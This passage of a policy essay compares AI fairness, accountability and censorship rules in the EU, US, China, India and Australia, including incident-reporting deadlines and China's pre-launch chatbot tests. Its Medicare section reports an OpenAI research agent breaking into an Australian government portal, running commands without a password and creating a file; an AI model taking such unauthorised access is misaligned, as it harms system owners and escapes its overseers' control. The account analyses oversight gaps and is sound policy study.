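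A company can't check whether its software treats Roma applicants worse unless it knows which applicants are Roma, and EU law tightly restricts the use of data about ethnicity or health. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias if nothing else would work and they secured the data and later deleted it. The Omnibus extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers of other AI. National Law Review reports that the EU's data-protection bodies had asked that any such use remain limited to what is strictly necessary. The text doesn't require most of these companies to test for bias. Providers of high-risk hiring tools will have to, but that duty takes effect well after the permission does.

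### The United States: intent or effect

American civil rights law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. In an employment case about disparate impact, the worker must first show the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business. Even if the employer does so, the worker can still win by pointing to a less harmful alternative.

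For the first step, regulators use a rule of thumb from US federal guidelines issued in 1978. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The bank's software approves 50% of group A and 80% of group B, a ratio of 62.5%, so an employer with those figures would have to explain them. It could justify the gap by showing that its test predicts job performance. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on hiring, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question of whether a screen measures what the job requires applies to software as well as it did to written tests.

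Disparate impact matters for AI because applicants can rarely prove intent when a model screens them. In a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, an older Black man says its tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). In July, Hill (2026) reported in *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* that a federal judge had refused to dismiss the case. That ruling lets the claims go forward but does not establish that the software discriminated.

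The federal government, meanwhile, is withdrawing from this kind of enforcement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of rules based on disparate impact, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, then removed the "effects test" from its rules on equal access to credit, which had included it since 1977. The change took effect on 21 July 2026. The law firm Husch Blackwell (2026) counts roughly 64,500 public comments on it, most of them opposed. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC is close to withdrawing its decades-old guidelines on disparate impact.

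Supporters of the retreat say that equal treatment means judging each person without regard to race. They argue that a company fearing liability for unequal results will adjust its decisions until the racial totals look right, which is itself discrimination. The tests above partly support this argument, because equalising selection rates between groups A and B would require different standards for them. But disparate-impact law requires a company to justify a gap, not to eliminate it. The bank could justify its gap by showing that its warnings are accurate and that no fairer method works as well. Without that duty, a lender has less reason to find out whether its model harms one group needlessly.

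Fair housing groups and two firms that test lending models for bias have sued over the credit rule. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments will run until 12 January 2027 and expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually. It also warns that the credit statute lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims.

The Supreme Court has already taken a related case. Parents in Maryland say that a school district designed a neutral admissions policy to reduce the number of Asian American pupils in selective schools. Lower courts dismissed the claim because those pupils were still not underrepresented compared with the applicants, even though their share had fallen after the change (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). The outcome may depend on whether the justices compare the pupils' share of places with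 their share of applicants or with their share of places before the policy. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could affect employment law too.

### Colorado's first law and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required companies to look for discrimination before anyone sued. It defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful treatment and unlawful impact. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) explains that companies using high-risk systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination, run risk-management programmes and assess each system's effects.

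The act never took effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first was "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

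The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. A company must tell people when software materially influences a decision about a job, home, loan, insurance, schooling, health care or public benefits. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role. They can then correct false personal data, but not predictions or scores. They can also ask for a review by someone with the authority to overrule the software, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

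These rights help people whose files contain mistakes much more than people whose data is accurate but whose group the model treats unfairly, because that unfairness shows up only when someone compares many files. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says Colorado is giving up the concept of algorithmic discrimination altogether. The privacy group EPIC (2026) objects that many industries are exempt and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties.

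Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) is more optimistic. The law confirms that people can sue both the developer and the user of a system under existing state discrimination law. It divides fault between them and voids most contract terms that would shift the cost from one to the other. Goodwin thinks the risk of being sued may persuade companies to test for bias anyway. Large software vendors with many customers probably will, but a small employer may decide that a lawsuit is unlikely, particularly when rejected applicants can't see the overall pattern of rejections.

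### India and China: other groups, other wrongs

American research on fairness concentrates on race and sex. In India, the central categories also include caste, religion and language. Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 36 scholars and activists for *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021) and concluded that methods built for Western countries often fail in India. Those methods assume that the data describes the people it is supposed to. Where women share a phone with their family, its records may describe several people, and the poorest may leave no records at all. Removing a "caste" column is not enough to prevent caste discrimination, because a surname or an occupation can reveal caste.

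A model can also be unfair because it works better in some languages than in others. If it works well in English but poorly in Santali, Santali speakers are worse off even if the model never rejects anyone. India's constitution prohibits the state from discriminating by caste, but the country has no dedicated AI law. Government guidelines from November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws. They list "fairness and equity" among seven principles, but developers can endorse that principle without testing their models for caste bias.

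China's rules focus on consumers and workers. The Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations, in force since March 2022, forbid platforms from using people's preferences and buying habits to set unreasonably different prices. The rule targets what Chinese consumers call *shashu* (杀熟), or "fleecing regulars", in which a loyal customer sees a higher price than a new customer for the same hotel room. American civil rights law would not ordinarily treat this as discrimination, because loyal customers are not a protected group.

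The provisions also say that platforms directing workers must protect those workers' pay and rest, and must improve the algorithms that allocate orders, set pay and working hours, and impose penalties. In 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps kept shortening time limits, which pushed riders to speed and run red lights. Guidance from seven government departments in July 2021 told delivery platforms to relax deadlines and stop using the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders. None of the three statistical tests would detect this harm, since an app could impose the same dangerous deadline on every rider.

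China also has rules on group discrimination. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age, occupation and health. But these duties apply to companies that serve the public, not to the police, so they do not protect minorities from discrimination by the state. In 2019, Human Rights Watch documented a policing system that singles out people for investigation in Xinjiang, where the state has detained Muslims on a vast scale. The EU's rules for high-risk AI, by contrast, cover law enforcement, with exceptions.

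### Do catastrophic risks crowd out present harms?

Many fairness scholars object to how catastrophic-risk researchers use the word "safety". In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on an earlier critique of language models replied to an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. They argued that talk of powerful machine minds distracts from exploited workers, synthetic media and the concentration of power. They also argued that it hides the responsibility of the companies that choose to build and deploy these systems.

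Catastrophic-risk researchers answer that people can worry about one harm without worrying less about another, and that a society can regulate both hiring software and AI help with biological weapons. Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it but did not reduce their concern about present harms such as bias, which still worried them more than existential risk did.

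The experiments measured public opinion, but the scholars' complaint is also about budgets and institutions. Britain is a good example of the institutional problem. When it renamed its AI Safety Institute, the government said the body would not focus on bias. Colorado is weaker evidence. Its fairness law did not survive while California's catastrophe law did, but opposition to anti-discrimination rules explains that outcome better than fear of extinction does. The pressure on Colorado came from a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI and from the Trump administration, which EPIC says made the act a prime target. The same administration has ordered agencies not to buy "woke AI".

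Some researchers want a definition of safety that includes both groups. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that equating safety with existential risk excludes researchers with other motives, misleads the public about the field, and leads people who doubt predictions of existential risk to resist safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and sorted the risks into eight types. The most common type was noisy or unusual data, an ordinary engineering problem. Only some papers on the least common type discussed existential risk directly.

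The review shows that safety research is broader than its public image, but it is less useful for deciding whether safety includes fairness. The database search looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so it would miss a paper on discrimination that used none of them, and discrimination is not one of the eight types. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the method also left out most preprints and online forums, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. The review's evidence supports an alliance of catastrophic-risk researchers with traditional safety engineers more clearly than with fairness scholars.

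Kasirzadeh connects fairness to catastrophic risk more directly in *Two types of AI existential risk* (2024). She distinguishes a sudden catastrophe from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms, such as manipulation and growing inequality, weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived destroys it. If she is right, reducing discrimination would also reduce catastrophic risk. But the argument needs evidence that these harms combine this way, and it may persuade few fairness scholars, who think a wrongful refusal matters even if civilisation is in no danger.

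The two communities already share some tools. Karvonen and Marks located the patterns inside a model that represent race and sex and neutralised them, which reduced the hiring bias they had found, usually to below 1%. The technique comes from interpretability, which many safety researchers value as a way to detect deception. MIT Technology Review ran its caste test on Inspect, software that Britain's AI Security Institute built for testing advanced models.

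## Safety as accountability: who must answer, and to whom

People who understand safety as accountability consider an AI system safe only if somebody has to answer for it. An applicant rejected by biased software, for example, may want a fairer decision, but she may also want someone to explain the failure to a body that can act on it. People who hold this view don't have to agree on which harms matter most, because the same duty to answer can cover a biased hiring tool, an AI agent that escapes control or a chatbot's forbidden answer.

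### What counts as accountability

The political scientist Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He describes it as a relationship between an actor, such as a company, and a forum, such as a court, parliament or regulator. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

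Transparency is only part of accountability. A company that publishes a long safety report is transparent, but it is not accountable for the report's contents if nobody can question them or act on them. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, also differs from accountability, because a company can settle a lawsuit by paying the victim without ever explaining what happened.

Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence, so by his definition a company can be accountable without any risk of a fine. He also discusses "the problem of many hands", in which many people in a large organisation contribute to a decision and each can plausibly say that somebody else was responsible.

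### The European Union: answering before the sale

Under the EU AI Act, a company that makes a high-risk system must document how it designed, trained and tested the system. Before selling the system, the company carries out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements on data, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. The company then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which is also used on products such as toys and kettles. It must keep the documents for ten years.

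For most stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, the company does this assessment itself. Outside assessors are involved mainly with some biometric systems and with products, such as medical devices, that already need their approval. The forum usually becomes involved later. National market surveillance authorities can demand the documents, test the system and order the company to correct or withdraw it. The maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A person affected by a decision can complain to the authority and ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role in the decision.

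Under this arrangement, a signed record exists before anyone is hurt. But a company can have its paperwork in order and still sell a harmful product, and an authority needs skilled staff to notice. Nobody knows yet how well the authorities will do, because these duties, like the other high-risk rules, do not apply until December 2027.

The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but a revised directive on defective products expressly covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. To get compensation under it, an injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

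### The United States: answering after the harm

American law has no general approval process for AI products. People who believe a product harmed them can sue, and their lawyers can then demand internal emails and question employees under oath. Supporters like that courts are independent of the government of the day and judge actual injuries rather than predicted ones. Lawsuits work less well for people who can't afford a lawyer or don't know that software harmed them.

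State disclosure laws add duties that apply even when no one has been harmed. Private citizens cannot sue under California's SB 53, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for the largest developers. OpenAI spends more than $500,000 a day searching old records for misbehaving agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), so the maximum fine for one violation would pay for less than two days of the search.

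The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the forum with the widest reach, able to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices anywhere in the country. On 14 October 2026 it sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

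One likely line of inquiry, given the demand for marketing material, is whether the companies promised safeguards they didn't have. The offence would then be a false statement to customers, so a company that had promised nothing would be harder to pursue on this ground, however dangerous its models were. The FTC could instead call a practice unfair, but it would then have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh. In either case, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence. It obtains an order and fines the company if it breaks the order.

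A forum must also be fair for its judgements to carry weight. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, notes that the demand for testimony came on the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors. The company had already warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that politics drove the demand. An FTC spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had also received demands, but didn't name them.

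### China: the provider answers to the regulator

China's 2023 measures on generative AI hold a company that offers a chatbot to the public responsible for the chatbot's output, as the producer of that content. If the company finds illegal output, it must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. During an inspection, it must explain where its training data came from, how people labelled the data and how its algorithms work. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections, suspend the service and impose fines under other laws. Providers must also register before launch, so regulators see the product early.

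A defender of this system would say that it is clear which company is responsible and that the regulator can act quickly, without waiting for a victim to win a lawsuit. Victims can also sue. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered an AI platform to pay damages because users could generate pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, without the rights holder's permission.

Chinese providers answer mainly to officials, who decide what counts as a wrong and whom voters cannot remove. This is accountability by Bovens's definition, which doesn't require the forum, the body an actor answers to, to be democratic. China and its critics therefore disagree about whom providers should answer to.

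### When a company must report an incident

A forum can't question conduct it doesn't know about. Lawmakers therefore require some companies to report incidents, though they disagree about which incidents and how quickly.

| Rule | Who tells whom | Trigger | Deadline after discovery | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most capable models | Developer tells the AI Office | Serious incident | Under the Code of Practice: 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
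| EU, high-risk systems (in practice from December 2027) | Provider tells a national authority | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Developer tells the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer tells a state AI office | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
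| China, generative AI | Provider tells the regulator | Illegal content | "Promptly" | Fines, suspension |
| China, cybersecurity | Operator of the affected network tells the authorities | Incident above a set level of severity | 1 to 4 hours for most operators | Fines |
| Australia, critical infrastructure | Operator tells the government | Cyber incident | 12 hours if the impact is significant, otherwise 72 | Civil penalties |
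| Australia, ransomware | Business that pays a ransom tells the government | Payment | 72 hours | Civil penalties |
| Australia, AI developers | No specific duty | None | None | None |

A personal submission to the Department of Home Affairs gives the Australian deadline for critical infrastructure, and Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25* gives the one for ransom payments. The law encourages Australian businesses hit by other kinds of cyber incident to tell the national coordinator, but Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) lists this as voluntary.

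Owners of attacked networks, who need help quickly, have the shortest reporting deadlines. AI developers mostly have days to report an incident. Both deadlines are generally counted from when the company learns of the incident. This gives careless companies an advantage, because a company that never searches its records may never have anything to report.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government learned of it in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament.

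OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of its public products, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records or other personal information.

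OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of old test and training runs. They emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after the company knew about it. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

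If the deadlines in the table had applied, counted from 12 August, a report would have been due in New York by 15 August, in the EU by 17 August for a serious cybersecurity breach, and in California by 27 August. OpenAI would have missed all three deadlines, but probably none of these laws covered the breach.

The breach doesn't seem to meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and the published accounts don't describe any deception of OpenAI. New York's law was not yet in force. The EU's reporting duty may not cover a model the company never put on the market, a problem lawyers also raised about the Hugging Face attack. China's four-hour rule would have applied to the owner of a hacked Chinese website, not to the foreign developer of the agent. Even if one of these laws had applied, the report would have gone to authorities in California, New York,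 the EU or China, and none of the laws required OpenAI to tell the Australian government.

Australia had no such requirement either. Its main reporting duties fall on the organisation that suffers an incident, which is sensible when a hospital finds criminals in its network but fails when the victim doesn't know about the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to tell the authorities, according to Chronicle.lu's *OpenAI, Anthropic Tell Australia They Would Welcome Data Breach Rules* (2026).

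Sanctions were also uncertain. In September the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026)). As of November the company had faced no criminal penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether this was because OpenAI had broken no law. One difficulty is that Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data applies only to a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. The agent is not a person, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted it to enter the portal.

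Most of Bovens's elements were nevertheless present by October. Kwon flew in from the United States and explained that OpenAI had delayed because it "wanted to understand more of the facts". He admitted that its response "was not good enough". Jo Briskey, who chairs the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". The consequences were an apology, bad publicity and the prospect of a stricter law. But all of this depended on OpenAI's choice to send the email.

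The hearing also illustrated the problem of many hands. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September and did not mention the breach. Kwon said Altman didn't know about it, although others in the company did. A duty to report within days would give a company a strong reason to make sure that news of a breach reaches someone with the authority to report it.

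### Whether to punish or to encourage disclosure

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a government review of the case. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judges both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. The government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One is to consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of incidents that include "misaligned behaviour", meaning actions by a model that its developer did not intend. That would cover far more than California's law, since it doesn't depend on anybody being hurt.

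The review also proposes a "failure to prevent" offence, which would make a company criminally liable if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would no longer have to find an employee who intended the break-in. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because he thinks it is "almost impossible to fine them enough" (Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026)).

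This idea conflicts with the demand for prompt reports. OpenAI found the breach by searching its own records, and a company that expects to be prosecuted has a reason not to search. The review partly recognises this and suggests protections for developers who disclose incidents, modelled on existing rules that limit what the government may do with information that businesses volunteer after a cyberattack.

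Australia could combine the two by protecting companies that report on time and punishing those that conceal what they know or never look. It would still have to decide how to treat a company that reports promptly but was reckless beforehand. A rule that stops the report from being used as evidence, but lets investigators gather their own, would deal with some of these cases.

These are still plans. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date. The government intends to introduce a law in 2027 under which a regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to report rapidly or that refuse independent checks of their models. Before the breach, the government preferred to rely on existing laws and regulators, with a new safety institute to test models and advise,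 as set out in the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*.

An Australian parliamentary committee wants to go further and place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee also wants companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. This would give a middle-sized country some power over foreign companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to be the main customers of large data centres that still need Australian approval, though this investment also gives the government a reason to be lenient.

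### Who holds the state to account?

Governments write these rules and are also large users of AI. In the Medicare case, the Australian government had to answer to parliament for its own conduct, including the unread email and the nine days it took to reach the Prime Minister's office. A minister released the correspondence after Senator Fatima Payman requested it.

The official review was a weaker check because PM&C conducted it with the agencies involved, including Services Australia. It still faulted them, concluding that the government's procedures were not designed to recognise an incident of this kind. But when the government announced its response on 10 November, it released only the recommendations. Albanese suggested that the government withheld the full report for national security reasons. The report has since become public.

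Security is also the most common ground for exempting the state from AI rules:

- The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Police are covered but have exceptions. They may use live facial recognition in public to find kidnapping victims, stop an imminent attack or locate suspects in certain serious crimes, normally with advance approval from a court or an independent authority. They register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see.
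- In the United States, White House guidance from April 2025 requires federal agencies to test AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. It excludes national security systems, and agencies can grant themselves waivers.
- China's generative AI measures leave out the police and the security services. Its data protection law does bind state bodies, but if one of them breaks it, the usual remedy is an order from a higher office or the data regulator.
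- Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (2025) is separate from the arrangements for defence, intelligence and police agencies.

An organization exempt from an AI law is still subject to other laws. A European who believes an intelligence service has violated her rights may be able to go to a national court and eventually to the European Court of Human Rights. Chinese citizens can also sue government agencies, but the courts operate under the leadership of the Communist Party.

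Officials defend the exemptions by arguing that published details would show enemies what a system can do and how to evade it. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it doesn't rule out independent review, because a court or a parliamentary committee can examine classified evidence behind closed doors. The argument for exemption is much weaker where no such body has the access, the expertise and the power to order a change. Independent review matters most for policing and intelligence, because people can't opt out of a police database the way they can refuse to use a chatbot.

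### Why public trust is not a substitute

Governments sometimes treat high public trust as evidence that their approach to AI works. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG, reports that 46% of more than 48,000 people surveyed in 47 countries were willing to trust AI systems. The share was 57% across emerging economies and 39% across advanced ones. It was about three-quarters in India and two-thirds in China, compared with about two-fifths in the United States and Britain and a third in Germany.

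A November 2025 poll by the public relations firm Edelman covered about 1,000 people in each of five countries and found an even wider gap. In China 87% trusted AI, compared with 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States. The two surveys differ by about 20 points on China, which suggests that the wording of the question and the choice of respondents strongly affect the results.

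Neither survey tested any AI system, so they can't show whose systems deserve trust. Respondents can judge whether a chatbot has been useful to them, but not whether its developer has lost control of an agent. In July 2026, no Australian respondent could have taken the Medicare breach into account.

The Chinese figures may be high partly because people tell a stranger what they think the authorities want to hear. Researchers can test for this with a list experiment. They show one random group three harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. A second random group sees the same three plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, about 60% of the second group agreed with the sensitive statement, and no individual has revealed a view on it. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP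 in Surveys?* (2024). Support for the Communist Party was about 90% when they asked directly and between 50% and 70% in the list experiments.

Subtracting the same amount from the AI figures would be a mistake, because a question about AI is less dangerous to answer than one about the party, although it may not feel entirely safe where the state promotes the technology as a national goal. This explanation also fits India poorly, since India is an electoral democracy and its respondents were even more trusting than China's.

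Experience and expectations probably explain more. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in emerging economies used AI more, reported more training in it and saw more benefit from it. People whose incomes have risen along with new technology have reason to expect the next technology to help them too. The samples may exaggerate the difference, since online surveys in India and China tend to reach people who are younger, more urban and better educated than the general population. Some respondents in China may also trust AI because they trust the government that supervises it, though they have little independent information about how well it does so.

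## Safety as state control of information: how China's rules work

In China, a chatbot offered to the public must be politically safe as well as safe in ways that other countries would recognise. Before launch, its developer must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) that the model will rarely produce content the state forbids. A single procedure covers all of this content, which ranges from calls to overthrow the socialist system to racist abuse and leaked personal data.

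### The 2023 measures

The basic duties come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold the "core socialist values", twelve official values that include harmony, patriotism, freedom and democracy, and then lists banned content. In Sidley's English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the list begins with inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. It also includes separatism, damage to the country's image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information.

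The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a laboratory that develops a model without offering it to that public, or a service that a Chinese company offers only to users abroad.

The party's concern with algorithms predates chatbots. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traces it to a 2017 backlash against ByteDance's news apps, whose software chose what each user saw and so weakened the party's control over the public agenda. He calls information control a central goal of all three of China's early AI regulations, although each also has other aims, such as protecting delivery riders. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules required training data and answers to be "true and accurate", a standard Sheehan thought chatbots might never meet, but regulators made the final text much less strict.

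### What a company must do before launch

The national standard for generative AI services, in force since November 2025, turns these duties into tests. According to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), an English translation of the standard, a company should work through these steps:

1. It samples each data source, such as a website, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", it may not use the source. It samples again after collection.
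2. It filters all the data it has kept, using keywords, software classifiers and human checks. When assessors check at least 4,000 items by hand, 96% must be clean.
3. It treats the safety of the model's answers as a main measure of quality during training. It may tune the model on examples that its staff have labelled for safety, and a second person must approve each one.
4. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks and updates them at least once a month. Assessors put 1,000 or more of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk.
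5. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In samples of at least 300 from each set, the model must refuse 95% or more of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones.
6. It files the service with the CAC.

The standard also requires companies that use foreign data to combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. It counts data from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan as foreign.

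The standard is formally only a recommendation, and its figures for the question banks and refusals are in an appendix marked "for reference", though the 90% pass rate is in the main text. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the more demanding parts while Chinese companies release new models so quickly. But according to its introduction, the standard supports filing, so a company that ignores it risks not being allowed to launch.

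To file, a company normally sends its safety assessment, keyword list and test questions to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews them before the national office does. A company that only builds on a model someone else has filed can use a simpler registration. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services completed the filing in 2024. It also cites research by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which found that CAC teams auditing the models focused on how the models answered politically sensitive questions.

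After launch, the company must monitor what users type and suspend service to people who repeatedly enter forbidden material. It should also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, refresh it weekly, and assess the model again after any major update. From April to July 2025, the CAC ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". According to the CAC's own report, which Pan and Xu quote, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and the security company 360 improved its blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content.

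### Which of the 31 risks are political

| Group in the standard | Risks | What they cover | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Subversion; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism and social instability; terrorism; ethnic hatred; violence and pornography; false and harmful information; anything else the law bans | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other | 50 |
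| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition, other | 20 |
| Rights of other people | 7 | Health, use of a person's likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal data, other | 20 |
| Services with special safety needs | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine and finance | 20 |

Most of the 31 risks on the list would be familiar to a European regulator or an American company lawyer. Three, all in the first group, are openly political: subversion, harm to the nation's security or image, and threats to unity and stability. The list does not mention biological weapons or loss of control over AI. China discusses both in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework.

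The refusal test gives the three political risks more weight than their share of the 31 risks suggests. If a company writes only the minimum number of questions, these three risks account for 150 of the 2,000 test questions, or 7.5%, so a model could fail all 150 and still reach the 90% pass rate. They also account for 60 of the 500 questions that the model should refuse, or 12%. A model that answered all 60 would refuse at most 88% of the set and fail the refusal test.

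The familiar categories can also be used politically, in ways that someone who read only the English list of risks would not expect. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, examined sample questions that one of the bodies behind the standard helped write. In these samples, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, and academic research or public art can count as "terrorism and extremism".

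The standard also limits refusals. Some of the questions a model should answer are about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by blocking every mention of politics. Its answers have to be acceptable, which gives developers a reason to train it to give official answers.

### Labels, companions and an expected law

Rules in force since 1 September 2025 require companies to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The label must be visible or audible where people might be misled. The file's metadata must also carry a hidden label that identifies the provider. Platforms check for the hidden label when a user posts something, and they mark the post as suspected AI content if they find other signs that it was AI-generated. The rules are meant to prevent fraud and confusion, but the hidden labels can also help the authorities trace who made a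 piece of content.

In July 2026 the CAC and four other bodies added rules for AI companions, chatbots that offer "sustained emotional interaction". Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that providers must remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, warn users who show signs of dependency and intervene in a crisis. It cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, over 20% of whom said they wanted to chat only with AI. The rules also ban virtual romantic partners and relatives for minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Shortly before the rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew user-created characters from Doubao and Qwen, two of the largest chatbots (Stanciuc, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, 2026).

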